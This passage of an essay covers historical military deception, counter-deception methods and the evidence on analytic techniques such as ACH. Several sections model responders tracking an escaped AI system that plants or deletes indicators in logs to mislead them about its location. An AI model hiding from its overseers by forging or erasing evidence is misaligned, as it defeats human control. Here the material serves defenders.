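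Some of the evidence from 1941 supports her view. In *Stalin and Intelligence*, Holloway acknowledges that the information Stalin received was inconsistent. Steury criticises Murphy for treating too much of it as warning of an invasion. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, were not necessarily connected with one.

Noise alone should have left Stalin uncertain, though, and uncertainty about an invasion would have given him good reason to move his troops into defensive positions. He was confident enough not to. Whaley made this objection in his book on Barbarossa and attributed Stalin's confidence to German deception. That confidence is evidence that noise wasn't the full explanation, but it doesn't show that German deception was the cause, because a stubborn Stalin could have deceived himself.

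Richard Betts argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. He blames them less on the people who gather information than on the leaders who use it, and he doubts that reform can do much to prevent them. An agency that becomes quicker to warn of attacks will raise more false alarms, and leaders will learn to ignore its warnings.

Heuer makes a similar criticism of Abraham Ben-Zvi, who studied five surprise attacks, including those of 1941 and 1973. In each case, leaders discounted evidence of an approaching attack because it conflicted with their assumptions, so Ben-Zvi proposed giving such evidence more weight. But he studied only failures, and without counting the times leaders rightly dismissed alarming evidence as a manoeuvre or a bluff, nobody can tell whether his advice would have done more good than harm. Cynthia Grabo, an American specialist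 in warning of attacks quoted in Bruce (2020), thought that even experts might sometimes be as vulnerable to deception as novices.

Betts could be right that some failures will always happen and still be wrong about a particular one. To show that a deceiver caused a failure, historians need evidence that the deceiver intended the false belief, that the false signal reached the decision-makers, and that they acted differently because of it. Evidence that the signal changed their actions is the hardest to find. It helps to know when the belief began, because a deception cannot have created a belief that already existed, though it may have sustained it.

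On these tests, the case for deception is strongest in 1941 and 1973. The Germans planned to disguise their build-up, and their rumours of coming demands reached Stalin, who spent his last weeks of peace waiting for those demands. In 1973 Israel had formed the Concept itself, but without Egypt's exercises its analysts would have struggled to find an innocent reason for so many troops at the canal. The case is weaker for Mincemeat, which also reached Hitler, because he already feared for the Balkans. It is also weaker for 2023, because although Hamas intended to mislead Israel, Israel's most serious error concerned a plan it had already obtained.

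Historians can also compare the people who were fooled with those who saw the same false signals and were not. Siman-Tov knew about the Egyptian exercise and still suspected an attack. Stalin's commanders Semyon Timoshenko and Georgy Zhukov believed a German deserter whose warning Stalin dismissed as a provocation. This suggests that deception alone was not enough. The comparison is biased, because investigators look for the people who turned out to be right and tend to forget the many others who predicted attacks that never came. But it does identify decisions that the deceivers did not control. Siman-Tov's superior could have passed on his report, and Stalin could have listened to his generals several hours earlier.

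## How much should investigators trust evidence that may have been planted?

People can be too suspicious of their sources, as Stalin was when he dismissed true warnings as provocations, or not suspicious enough, as German intelligence was when it trusted agents who were working for Britain. Investigators can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to work out how much weight to give evidence that an adversary may have planted.

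The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 75% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 1, because the event is three times as likely to happen as not. When new evidence arrives, an investigator multiplies the existing odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

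### One indicator that the system could plant

Suppose an escaped AI system is running at either site A or site B. Responders think the two are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. They then see an indicator that points to A, such as a record of unusually heavy computing there. This indicator appears 90% of the time when the system is at A and 5% of the time, by coincidence, when it is at B. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18, so the odds become 18 to 1 and the probability that the system is at A rises to about 95%.

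Now suppose the system plants the indicator 40% of the time when it is at B. The indicator still appears by coincidence in 5% of the remaining cases, so the total chance of seeing it when the system is at B is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 0.43. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.90/0.43, about 2.1, and the probability of A is only 68%.

The record looks the same in both cases and may be genuine, but it is weaker evidence in the second because responders would often see it even if A were the wrong site. If the system could also delete the genuine indicator, and did so 40% of the time when it was at A, the ratio would fall further, to about 1.3, and the probability that the system was at A would fall to 56%.

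Nobody would know the true planting rate during an incident, but responders can try several values. The probability of A is still 90% at a planting rate of 5%, and 86% at a rate of 10%. If the system always planted the indicator when it was at B, the probability of A would drop to 47%, slightly below where it started, because the indicator would then appear more often when the system was at B than when it was at A. Responders can narrow the range by asking who could write to the record and whether the system could have known that anyone would read it.

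### Why three indicators can be worth less than one

Three genuine indicators of the same quality would settle where the system is if they were independent, meaning that, for a given location, the appearance of one makes the others no more or less likely. Their likelihood ratios would then multiply to 18 × 18 × 18, or 5,832, and the chance that the system is at B would fall to about 1 in 5,800.

But suppose the system controls all three indicators and plants them together, again 40% of the time when it is at B. If it is at A, the probability that all three appear is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. If it is at B, the probability is 0.400, since three coincidences at once are too rare to matter. The ratio is about 1.8, lower than the 2.1 for a single indicator.

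| What responders see | Likelihood ratio for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| One honest indicator | 18 | 95% |
| One indicator that the system could plant | 2.1 | 68% |
| Three honest, independent indicators | 5,832 | 99.98% |
| Three indicators that the system could plant together | 1.8 | 65% |
| The same three, plus one that the system cannot touch | 33 | 97% |
| The same three, but the untouchable one is missing | 0.19 | 16% |

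Seeing all three indicators lowers the probability of A because a real trace would produce the full set only 73% of the time, whereas this deceiver always supplies all three. If exactly two appeared, the likelihood ratio would be about 57 and the probability of A would be 98%. But responders shouldn't rely on that result, because it assumes a deceiver who never leaves an indicator out.

Independence therefore matters more than quantity. One indicator that the system cannot tamper with restores most of the lost confidence when it is present, and outweighs the other three when it is absent. Ten logs on a machine that an intruder controls are closer to one source than to ten. The Germans mistook Juan Pujol's 27 sub-agents for separate sources, when he had invented them all. Honest sources can also lack independence, for example if two companies rely on the same faulty list of addresses.

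### When should doubt change the decision?

As with a shutdown, disconnecting a site is worthwhile when the probability that the system is there, multiplied by the damage prevented, exceeds the cost. If disconnection costs $3 million and would prevent $20 million of damage if the system is there, it is worthwhile when that probability is above 15%.

Site A passes that test even if the system always plants the indicator when it is at B, so responders can disconnect A without determining whether the indicator is genuine. The probability that the system is at B is 5% if the indicator is certainly genuine, but 32% if the system may have planted it. Because of that doubt, responders should disconnect B as well.

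If disconnecting a site costs $15 million, the threshold rises to 75%. A genuine indicator would justify disconnecting A, but one that may have been planted would not justify disconnecting either site. If the indicator may have been planted, responders should look for another that the system cannot tamper with. Finding it would raise the probability of A to 97%, and not finding it would raise the probability of B to 82%. Either result would justify disconnecting the more likely site, with an average net benefit of about $3.3 million. The check is worth waiting for if the delay would cost less than that.

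This rule considers only average losses, and officials might reasonably accept a higher average loss to avoid a catastrophe. The probabilities would also be rough guesses, but working through them would show responders which doubts they need to resolve.

### Can a deceiver fool a fully rational target?

The 40% planting rate was arbitrary. A real deceiver would choose how often to plant evidence, and the best rate would depend on how much the target trusts that evidence. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Hespanha argues in *Application and Value of Deception* that deception can arise even between strictly rational players, so it does not depend on human weakness.

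A simplified version of D-Day shows how hard it is, in theory, to make a lie work. Suppose the Allies gain 2 by landing at an undefended Calais, 1 by landing at an undefended Normandy, and nothing by landing where the Germans are waiting. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. Either side could exploit a predictable opponent, so both have to choose at random. The Germans do best to defend Calais two-thirds of the time, and the Allies do best to attack Normandy two-thirds of the time. The Germans then defend the wrong place five times in nine, even though they have made no mistake and nobody has lied to them.

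Now suppose the Allies can send the Germans a message about where they will land, without using any resources. The Allies would lie if the Germans believed the message and tell the truth if the Germans assumed the opposite, so rational Germans would ignore it. The Allies would then gain nothing by sending it.

In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) also starts from D-Day, and explains how lies can succeed if some players may not be fully rational. Suppose that four attackers in five naively announce their real target, which is Calais half the time, and that the fifth always announces Calais and attacks Normandy. The defender knows how common liars are but cannot tell which attackers are lying. An announcement of Calais is true two times in three, so if both places matter equally, a rational defender should believe it, and will be fooled one time in three.

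In some versions of Crawford's model, rational players exploit naive ones without being fooled themselves. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) describes other versions in which a rational liar sometimes fools a rational target.

Hendricks and McAfee's own model has no naive players. An attacker divides its forces between two targets and knows which matters more. The defender has a force of the same size and, before deploying it, receives a signal that points to one of the targets. The more the attacker sends to a target, the more likely the signal is to point there. Misdirection therefore weakens the attack on the more important target, because it uses troops that could have gone there.

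The result depends on how well the signal reveals where the larger force is. At the threshold, the chance that the signal points to a target equals the share of the attacker's forces there, so it points to a target with 70% of the forces 70% of the time. If the signal is noisier than this, the attacker always makes a small feint and sends most of its forces to the real target. The defender favors the target the signal indicates, which is usually the real one.

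When the signal is more revealing, a small feint can't hide the main force. A large feint every time would also fail, because the defender would learn to do the opposite of what the signal indicated. The attacker therefore has to be unpredictable, sometimes committing everything to the real target and sometimes sending more than half of its forces to the wrong one.

In the extreme case, the signal always identifies the larger force. If only one target matters, the defender sends three-quarters of its troops to the place the signal indicates. If the attacker has committed everything to the real target, it has a full army there against three-quarters of one, an advantage of a quarter of an army. If it has sent slightly more than half its army elsewhere as a feint, it has almost half an army at the real target against a quarter of one, which is also an advantage of about a quarter. The attacker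 therefore does about equally well with either plan.

An attacker would rather face a signal that is almost pure noise, which would double that advantage to one half. But among revealing signals, it prefers the more revealing one, because a smaller feint can then create the false impression. So better sensors can help an attacker in this model if they show the defender where the larger force is but not which target matters.

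Hendricks and McAfee class the Normandy invasion as a case with a noisy signal, in which the feint should be small. The small staff behind the Allied deceptions fits that classification. But Hendricks and McAfee also say the Allies dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy, which fits it less well.

In these models, a deceiver can mislead a fully rational target only if the target cannot see the real plan, the evidence is still worth using on average, and something stops the deceiver from making the evidence worthless. In Hendricks and McAfee's model, the deceiver is held back by what it must give up to make a feint, and in Crawford's by the possibility that the other side is naive. Slides from an earlier (2001) version of Crawford's paper, *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, mention another way to mislead a target, which the economist Joel Sobel described in 1985. An enemy can build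 a reputation as a friend and use it later, much as a double agent does.

The models also assume that the defender knows how reliable the signals are and what the attacker's goal is. Responders to an escaped AI system might know neither, so the models cannot predict how often deception would fool them. The models do suggest giving more weight to signals that take more resources to produce. A system with access to a log can add a false entry with almost no effort, but heavy computing at a decoy site would use chips that the system needs elsewhere.

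### What too much suspicion cost the CIA

A deceiver also gains when investigators reject true evidence. Responders who dismissed the honest indicator in the example would go back to a 50% chance for each site, when they could have been 95% sure. The CIA rejected true evidence on a much larger scale in its work against the Soviet Union.

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff, which protected the agency against enemy spies and deception, from 1954 to 1974. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), a history based mostly on classified CIA studies, shows that his fears of deception had some foundation. As a young officer in wartime London, he had learned how the British used German spies to deceive Germany. In the 1920s, the Soviet secret police had controlled the Trust, a supposed opposition group that several Western intelligence services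 supported. Communist Poland ran a similar deception against the United States and Britain from 1948 to 1952. Kim Philby, a close friend of Angleton's in British intelligence, turned out to be a Soviet spy.

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a Soviet KGB officer who defected in December 1961, encouraged these fears. At first he said he knew of one Soviet agent in the CIA, code-named Sasha, and said that no Soviet agent there was as senior as the head of a country desk. By October 1964 he was accusing five CIA employees and suggesting that there might be 30 Soviet agents. Only the Sasha lead proved correct, and Sasha had stopped working for the CIA in 1961. According to Royden, Golitsyn based the other accusations on his general knowledge of KGB methods and on CIA files the agency had let him read. Royden also suspects that some of the ideas came from Angleton. If so, the two men's agreement was not independent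 confirmation.

Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, contacted the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in January 1964. He had already identified a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty. He also said that the KGB had never recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, which made it urgent to know whether he was telling the truth. Golitsyn and Angleton thought the KGB had sent him. The examiner who gave Nosenko his first lie-detector test said he had been told beforehand that Nosenko was a plant and that the test was meant to break his story. The CIA held Nosenko in near-total isolation from August 1965 to October 1967. In 1968 the FBI and the CIA's own Office of Security each concluded that he was genuine, but Angleton never accepted this.

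In 1976, John Hart, a former senior operations officer, reviewed the case with a small team, and the CIA (2019) later declassified the report. Intelligence officers normally check a source's claims against those of independent sources. Hart found that Angleton's theory, which critics called the Monster Plot, had made this impossible, because if the KGB might be directing every Soviet source, none could be assumed to be independent. Anyone who supported Nosenko became another suspect, and Golitsyn seemed the only reliable witness because he alone disagreed.

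Some officers even counted confirmation against a source. Nosenko suggested that the CIA try to recruit two Soviet officials he knew, including Vladimir Suslov, who worked at the United Nations in New York. The CIA had already heard of Suslov through other sources, which a July 1964 memorandum described as "supporting our suspicion that he is being offered to us". By Bayes' rule, the other reports would support that suspicion only if they were more likely when a lead was planted than when it was real, which means a likelihood ratio above 1.

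Angleton extended the same suspicion to some of the best sources the United States had. He came to believe that the KGB controlled Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel whose information had helped the United States during the Cuban missile crisis and whom the Soviet Union executed in 1963. He also distrusted Dmitri Polyakov, another of the CIA's most productive Soviet agents. Peter Karlow, a CIA officer, had to resign even though the FBI had concluded that he was not Sasha. The accusations stopped the career of another officer, Richard Kovich. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family. David Murphy, who headed the Soviet division and had come to share Angleton's view of Nosenko, also became a suspect.

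Veterans told Royden that the theory had paralysed operations against the Soviet Union, but nobody has measured the damage. Hart wrote in a report for the CIA that there was no time to study it in depth, and that "Nobody knows" how many more agents the agency could have gained. Hart explained that the loss was probably serious because almost all the CIA's sources on Soviet and Eastern European military plans had volunteered, so treating volunteers as plants meant turning away the people the agency most needed.

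Hart also thought that the officers should have started by assuming a much lower chance that Nosenko was a plant. He found no record that the Soviet Union had ever used an acknowledged Soviet citizen to infiltrate a major non-communist government. A completely successful plant would leave no record, which weakens this argument. But to plant Nosenko, the KGB would also have had to risk letting one of its own officers talk to the CIA for years, and Royden credits Nosenko with information on some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 KGB agents or contacts.

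Nosenko did lie about some things, including his rank. John Schindler, a former counterintelligence official quoted by The Washington Times (2023), calls the debate over him real and divisive but thinks that some of Angleton's critics have overblown it. Even a sceptic such as Heuer feared that his position on Nosenko would stop him from advancing in operations, according to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, a tribute in the CIA's journal.

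Hart criticised the officers for treating sources as either completely trustworthy or a threat to national security. They could have doubted what Nosenko said about his rank and still used his leads, checking each one separately. Similarly, responders who find a false entry in a log have good reason to doubt everything else the same intruder could have altered, but no new reason to doubt records outside the intruder's reach, such as a power company's meter readings.

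## Which counter-deception practices worked?

Intelligence services have tried to expose deception by provoking the enemy to react, comparing different kinds of sources, authenticating messages, appointing official sceptics and using structured methods of analysis. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from a few wartime cases. Controlled experiments have tested structured analysis more than the other practices, with disappointing results.

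### The water shortage at Midway

In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers could read enough Japanese naval messages to know that Japan planned a large attack on a place it called "AF". Analysts in Hawaii were confident that AF was Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific. Some officers in Washington thought it was Samoa, the US West Coast or Hawaii itself. Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, could not commit his limited forces on a hunch, according to the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency.

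Jasper Holmes, one of the analysts in Hawaii, knew that Midway relied on machinery for its fresh water. He proposed using the undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept, to order the garrison to report by unencrypted radio that the machinery had failed. On 22 May an Allied listening station in Melbourne circulated a decrypted Japanese report that AF had only enough water for two weeks. The Melbourne staff added that they had asked Hawaii to check whether the message was authentic, so they apparently did not know about the ruse.

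In *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, Parker says he once wrote that no direct evidence of the episode existed because he had searched the fleet's message files and war diary for May 1942 and found no trace of the order. Donald Showers, who as a young ensign had sat at the desk next to Holmes, then wrote to him and described the conversation. The case therefore depends on the surviving Japanese report and the memories of people who were there.

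It was a good test because the analysts knew beforehand what each answer would mean. If AF was Samoa, the Japanese had no reason to report that AF was short of water. The analysts also sent the order over a channel the Japanese could not intercept, and read the answer in messages the Japanese believed were secret.

Few investigators will have both of those advantages. An enemy who realised that Midway's message was bait could have reported the shortage under a false code name, making the Americans more confident in the wrong answer. The test also could not show whether the Japanese plans to attack AF were genuine, only which place AF was. It mostly settled an existing dispute, since American codebreakers had first linked AF to Midway in March.

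The Japanese could have run a test of their own. American radio operators were sending false traffic to suggest that two aircraft carriers were still in the South Pacific, when the carriers were on their way to ambush the Japanese fleet. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) suggests that a realistic Japanese feint towards New Guinea or Australia in late May might have exposed the deception, because no carriers would have come to meet it. But a feint would have used ships and fuel, and the carriers' absence could also have meant that the Americans had recognised the feint and ignored it.

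### How R. V. Jones checked his sources

In June 1940 the British physicist R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, was trying to find out whether German bombers could follow radio beams to British cities at night. A decrypted German message mentioned something called "Knickebein" and gave a position in the English Midlands. A German prisoner, unaware of a hidden microphone, told another prisoner that the British would never find the equipment. Jones then asked an engineer about the receiver that German bombers carried for landing in bad weather, and learned that it was far more sensitive than landing required.

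A leading radio expert doubted that the beams could reach so far. Jones put his case to Churchill on 21 June, and that night a British aircraft equipped to detect such beams found two crossing near Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines. The decrypted message, the prisoner's remark and the receiver could each have been explained another way, but the aircraft had detected the beams themselves.

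Knickebein is an example of defeating concealment, because the Germans had hidden a real system. The Oslo Report was a suspected deception. In November 1939 an anonymous writer sent British diplomats in Norway several pages about German weapons, including radar and rockets, with a sample part from an electronic fuse. Some officials thought the Germans had planted it, partly because one person seemed unlikely to know so much. Jones considered each claim on its merits. Some details were wrong, but other sources confirmed one important claim after another, and he came to use the report as a guide to what the Germans might produce next. Its author was Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a physicist at Siemens who opposed the Nazis.

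Stech and Elsässer summarise the method that Jones later recommended. Investigators who find something odd should examine it using several kinds of source, such as radio intercepts and photographs, in finer and coarser detail. They should compare it with normal records, checking how much the data vary as well as their average, because a forger may get the average right but make the data too regular. They can also stage an experiment that forces the enemy to reveal more evidence.

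Most of the stories about Jones come from his own memoir, and he presumably remembered his successes best. His problems also suited his method. A radio beam that guides bombers to Derby has to reach Derby, where anyone with the right receiver can detect it, but no instrument can detect an enemy's intentions.

### The missing security checks in the Netherlands

The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which supported sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe, had its radio operators include a security check in each message, such as a deliberate mistake at a set place. An operator would leave out the check if the Germans had captured him. On 6 March 1942 the Germans arrested Huub Lauwers, an SOE operator in The Hague, and made him continue transmitting. He left out his check, and staff in London noticed but carried on as before.

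German officers then used his radio to arrange parachute drops. They waited for the new agents, took their radios as well, and eventually ran more than a dozen links with London. They captured more than 50 agents and later killed most of them.

SOE's staff could explain the missing checks innocently, because frightened agents often forgot them and poor reception garbled many messages. Each missing check was therefore weak evidence on its own, but a merely forgetful agent would have remembered sometimes. The staff also had strong reasons to want the Dutch network to be real, since they had built it and it seemed to be thriving.

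Leo Marks, who was in charge of SOE's codes, became suspicious because the Dutch agents hardly ever made coding mistakes bad enough to leave London unable to read their messages, while agents in other countries regularly did. This was the excessive regularity that Jones advised looking for. By Marks's account, a British operator later ended a transmission with "HH", the "Heil Hitler" that German operators used as a sign-off, and the operator in the Netherlands replied with "HH" by reflex. Even then, SOE did not treat the whole network as lost.

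Two of the captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped in August 1943 and reached Switzerland that November. The Germans used their radio link to London to report, falsely, that the two men were now working for the Gestapo. The British believed the radio messages over the men's own account and locked them up when they reached Britain.

The security check worked as intended, but SOE had no rule about what to do when one was missing. It could have refused to send agents to a suspect link until someone had confirmed the link by another route. That rule would have cut off some careless but genuine agents for a while, but it would also have taken the decision away from the people who most wanted to believe in the network. SOE made a further mistake in France in 1943, when a message from a captured operator arrived without his second check. London told him that he had forgotten it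 and should be more careful, which revealed to the Germans that a second check existed.

### Does every deception leave a clue?

*Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* (Porter, 2016) quotes Whaley's rule that every deception creates at least two incongruities, one in what it hides and one in what it shows instead. The disguised tanks at El Alamein illustrate the rule. A tank under a lorry-shaped cover still leaves tank tracks, and a dummy tank leaves none unless somebody adds them. *Cyber Counterdeception*, a 2014 chapter from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, notes that some writers credit Jones with the approach of looking for incongruities, including Michael Bennett and Edward Waltz, whose 2007 book is one of the few long works on counter-deception. Jones enjoyed practical jokes and had concluded that their point was to create an incongruity.

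The rule that every deception leaves a clue gives investigators somewhere to start, but the clue may be where nobody can see it, such as tank tracks on a night without reconnaissance flights. The rule is also hard to refute, because a believer can explain any successful deception by saying that the victim missed the clue. And incongruities are common even where nobody is running a deception operation. Yuri Nosenko had lied about his rank, but the CIA officers who took this as a sign of a Soviet plot were wrong.

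A patient deceiver can also make something unusual seem normal. Before three German warships escaped from Brest in February 1942, German signals staff jammed British radar stations at the same time each day. The operators came to believe that atmospheric conditions were causing the interference, so they did not recognise the jamming as a warning when the ships sailed.

Porter objects that the rule relies on physical limits that don't apply to computers. An inflatable aircraft requires materials and labour, whereas a false digital trace may need only keystrokes. Investigators of an intrusion also work from logs that the intruder may have edited, and they must judge whether an action such as moving a file was malicious. His objection is weaker for records the intruder can't reach, such as electricity readings, which are more like tank tracks.

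In *Stratagem*, Whaley concluded that deceivers almost always succeeded, even against victims who were skilled at deception themselves. For example, the British often deceived the Germans, but they believed Hitler might still invade Britain for more than a year after he had cancelled the invasion. However, Whaley's search for cases could easily have missed deceptions that fooled nobody, so the real detection rate could be much higher.

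He also noticed that intelligence analysts who identified dummy tanks or camouflaged guns corrected their estimates of the enemy's real forces. He found no case in which they had also mapped the fakes to see what the enemy wanted them to believe. Mapping them takes little effort and seems worth trying. A hundred dummy tanks in the south suggest that the enemy wants attention there, and perhaps that the attack will come somewhere else. He proposed checking any such pattern against rumours and troop movements.

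He also suggested watching channels that the deceiver cannot often corrupt without harming itself. A dictatorship uses its newspapers to tell its own officials what to think, so frequent false stories would confuse its own side. Nazi Germany still planted false stories in its newspapers for at least two major deceptions, so such a channel is safer than most but not fully reliable.

In *Detecting Deception*, an annotated bibliography compiled for a US government committee, Whaley (2006) was more hopeful than he had been earlier. He had studied 143 types of professional investigator, from doctors and art authenticators to magicians. He estimated that police and military analysts solve 90 to 95% of their mysteries by routine methods. The ones they fail to solve tend to involve sophisticated deception. He traced each breakthrough in detecting deception to one person working alone, usually someone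 curious, well informed and willing to return to a problem until it was solved. These people reasoned backwards from an odd effect to its most probable cause.

Marks and Jones fit this description well, but so does James Angleton, who was curious, persistent and knew a great deal about deception. Whaley studied successful detectives to find what they had in common. To know whether their qualities help, he would also have needed to count the people with the same qualities who saw plots that weren't there. Some specialists doubt that investigators have the advantage. *Cyber Counterdeception* cites Scot Macdonald, who argued in 2007 that deceivers generally do better as new technologies and channels appear.

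### Official sceptics

Intelligence services cannot rely on having someone like Marks in the right post, so some have assigned staff to look for deception. The United States has a Foreign Denial and Deception Committee, which brings together specialists in detecting foreign deception. In an interview on SpyCast (2022), Bill Parquette said the committee tries to anticipate an adversary's next move and follows up evidence that makes no sense. Stephen Heuser proposed a small cell for military headquarters in a 1996 US Naval War College paper, quoted in *Cyber Counterdeception*. Its members would work out how they would deceive their own side if they were the enemy, then look for evidence of that plan. Heuser thought this would be useful even if there were no deception, because it would reveal enemy options that the staff had overlooked.

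No public record shows how many deceptions independent counterintelligence staffs have caught, and these staffs have an incentive to find some. Angleton's counterintelligence staff at the CIA was separate from the officers who ran agents, and its independence allowed a mistaken theory to survive for years.

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small review department, often called the devil's advocate unit. It is informally known as *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its staff argue against the prevailing assessment and can send their papers to senior officials without approval from the analysts they criticise. Such a channel would have helped Binyamin Siman-Tov, the junior officer whose superior did not pass on his warning in 1973.

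Israel's devil's advocate unit still existed in October 2023, when the Hamas attack took the country by surprise again. Israeli press reports have said that the unit's head circulated warnings in the weeks before the attack. If so, the unit did its job but failed to persuade anyone. Busy officials can easily discount a devil's advocate because disagreeing is his job. The unit may have prevented other mistakes that never became public, but nobody can establish that from the published record.

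In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which a member had been told to play devil's advocate. Sincere disagreement led people to think of more original solutions. The participants were not intelligence analysts and nobody was trying to deceive them, but the result suggests that an organisation gains more from protecting real dissenters than from appointing devil's advocates in their place.

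### How does analysis of competing hypotheses work?

Investigators' own biases help deceivers, a point that Rothke, in *Counterdeception Principles and Applications for National Security*, a review of Bennett and Waltz's book, draws out. Richards Heuer designed a method to reduce those biases, called analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. It has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with people who hold different views.
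2. List the important evidence and arguments, including evidence that ought to exist but is missing.
3. Make a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits each hypothesis.
4. Revise the hypotheses, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Judge how likely each hypothesis is, mainly by trying to disprove it.
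6. Ask which few items the conclusion depends on, and what would follow if one of them were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones.
8. Say what future events would show that the conclusion was mistaken.

Working across the table is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory. A piece of evidence can fit several hypotheses, so the best hypothesis is usually the one with the least evidence against it.

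Stech and Elsässer applied the method to what the Japanese navy knew before Midway. The Japanese planned on the assumption that the invasion would surprise the Americans, who would then send their carriers to retake the atoll. The Americans might instead be surprised and stay away, or they might already know about the plan and be waiting. These are five of the 18 items in their table:

| Evidence | Surprised, then responds | Surprised, stays away | Waiting in ambush |
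|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese aircraft see two US carriers near the Solomon Islands in mid-May | Fits | Unclear | Does not fit |
| Radio traffic suggests the carriers are still in the South Pacific | Fits | Unclear | Does not fit |
| Every long-range Japanese flight to Midway is lost | Does not fit | Unclear | Fits |
| US patrols from Midway extend from 500 to 700 miles | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
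| Japanese intelligence on the Aleutian Islands is out of date | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last row shows why the fourth step matters. Poor intelligence on the Aleutians was a problem for Japan, but it could not help anyone choose between the hypotheses.

Of the 18 items, nine supported the official Japanese assumption and nine counted against it. Ten supported the ambush hypothesis, seven counted against it and one was uncertain. An analyst who saw that table would have had good reason to question the plan. Japanese officers had raised the possibility of an American carrier force on their flank during war games in early May, but an umpire's ruling prevented them from planning properly for it. According to Stech and Elsässer, the navy considered its evidence and hypotheses piecemeal.

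### Could the Japanese have seen the ambush coming?

Stech and Elsässer also think ordinary analysis of competing hypotheses can make an analyst easier to deceive. Analysts using it judge how well each hypothesis fits the evidence, and a deceiver can supply evidence that fits a false one. In their revised version, analysts add deception to the list of hypotheses and estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. In one of their examples, an analyst detects krypton gas, a possible sign of a nuclear weapons programme. If the country also uses krypton to test pipelines for leaks, the gas would often be present without any such programme. The country might even release it on purpose to frighten its neighbours.

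The Midway analysis started with a 70% chance that the Americans would be surprised and respond, and a 9% chance of an ambush. It then applied the evidence using a Bayesian network, a model that updates the probabilities of linked events. The probability of an ambush rose to 70% with the evidence available by May and to 98% by 3 June, the day before the battle.

The 98% figure is a poor measure of what the Japanese could have known, because Stech and Elsässer chose the probabilities themselves more than sixty years later, knowing how the battle ended. They also selected the evidence, and hindsight makes it much easier to tell which reports mattered. One of the 18 items in their table, the sighting of American carriers close to the Japanese fleet, happened on the morning of the battle. Without it, the official assumption has nine items in favour and eight against, and the ambush has nine in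 favour and seven against. These counts are close to a tie, so the near-certainty comes from the weights Stech and Elsässer gave the evidence.

Their more modest conclusion, that the evidence did not justify the Japanese planners' confidence, is sound. Some of the best clues were things that did not appear. After 17 May, for example, the Japanese kept hearing what seemed to be carriers in the South Pacific but never saw one. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, also found that counting missing evidence as well as observations improved performance.

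### What happened when researchers tested the method?

Heuer's own chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Later experiments do not support such a strong claim.

In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues published an experiment with 24 professionals, half of whom had experience of intelligence analysis. The participants received evidence in stages about the causes of an explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*, and some used ACH. Both experienced and inexperienced participants showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They mostly agreed about which hypothesis each item supported, but gave more weight to items that supported the hypothesis they preferred. ACH reduced the bias only among the inexperienced participants, and the groups were so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

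In a larger test, reported in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts either to use ACH, after training, or to work however they liked. Both groups worked on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers could calculate. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps of ACH. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and ACH may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. A 2018 paper by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami, which apparently covers the same analysts and so should not count as a separate experiment, found that the group without ACH was slightly more accurate.

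Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment used an intelligence scenario to test whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias or the tendency to give too much weight to information because of when it arrives. ACH had no statistically significant effect on either. In 2020 Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared ACH with a method in which people apply Bayes' rule in stages. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with pieces of evidence that were not independent. The failure to help with dependent evidence matters most for deception, because one deceiver may control several sources.

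Simple arithmetic did better in the 2018 study. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but it would presumably do much less against planted evidence that misled everyone in the same direction.

These experiments measured bias and accuracy, not whether people could catch a deceiver, so ACH might still help with that. It also leaves a written record that a colleague can check, which could be useful even if ACH doesn't improve the first analyst's judgement. But there is little reason to expect it to protect an investigation. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* proposes using a repeated version of ACH and devil's advocates when responding to cyber incidents. Organisations that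 adopt this should test it on staged incidents first.

### Which practices have the best evidence?

The table ranks the practices by how well the evidence supports their use against a deceiver.

| Practice | Historical evidence | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare physically different channels | Good: Jones used it successfully on several problems | Little direct testing, but probability theory supports it |
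| Provoke a reaction from the adversary | Good but sparse: Midway is the clearest case | Little direct testing |
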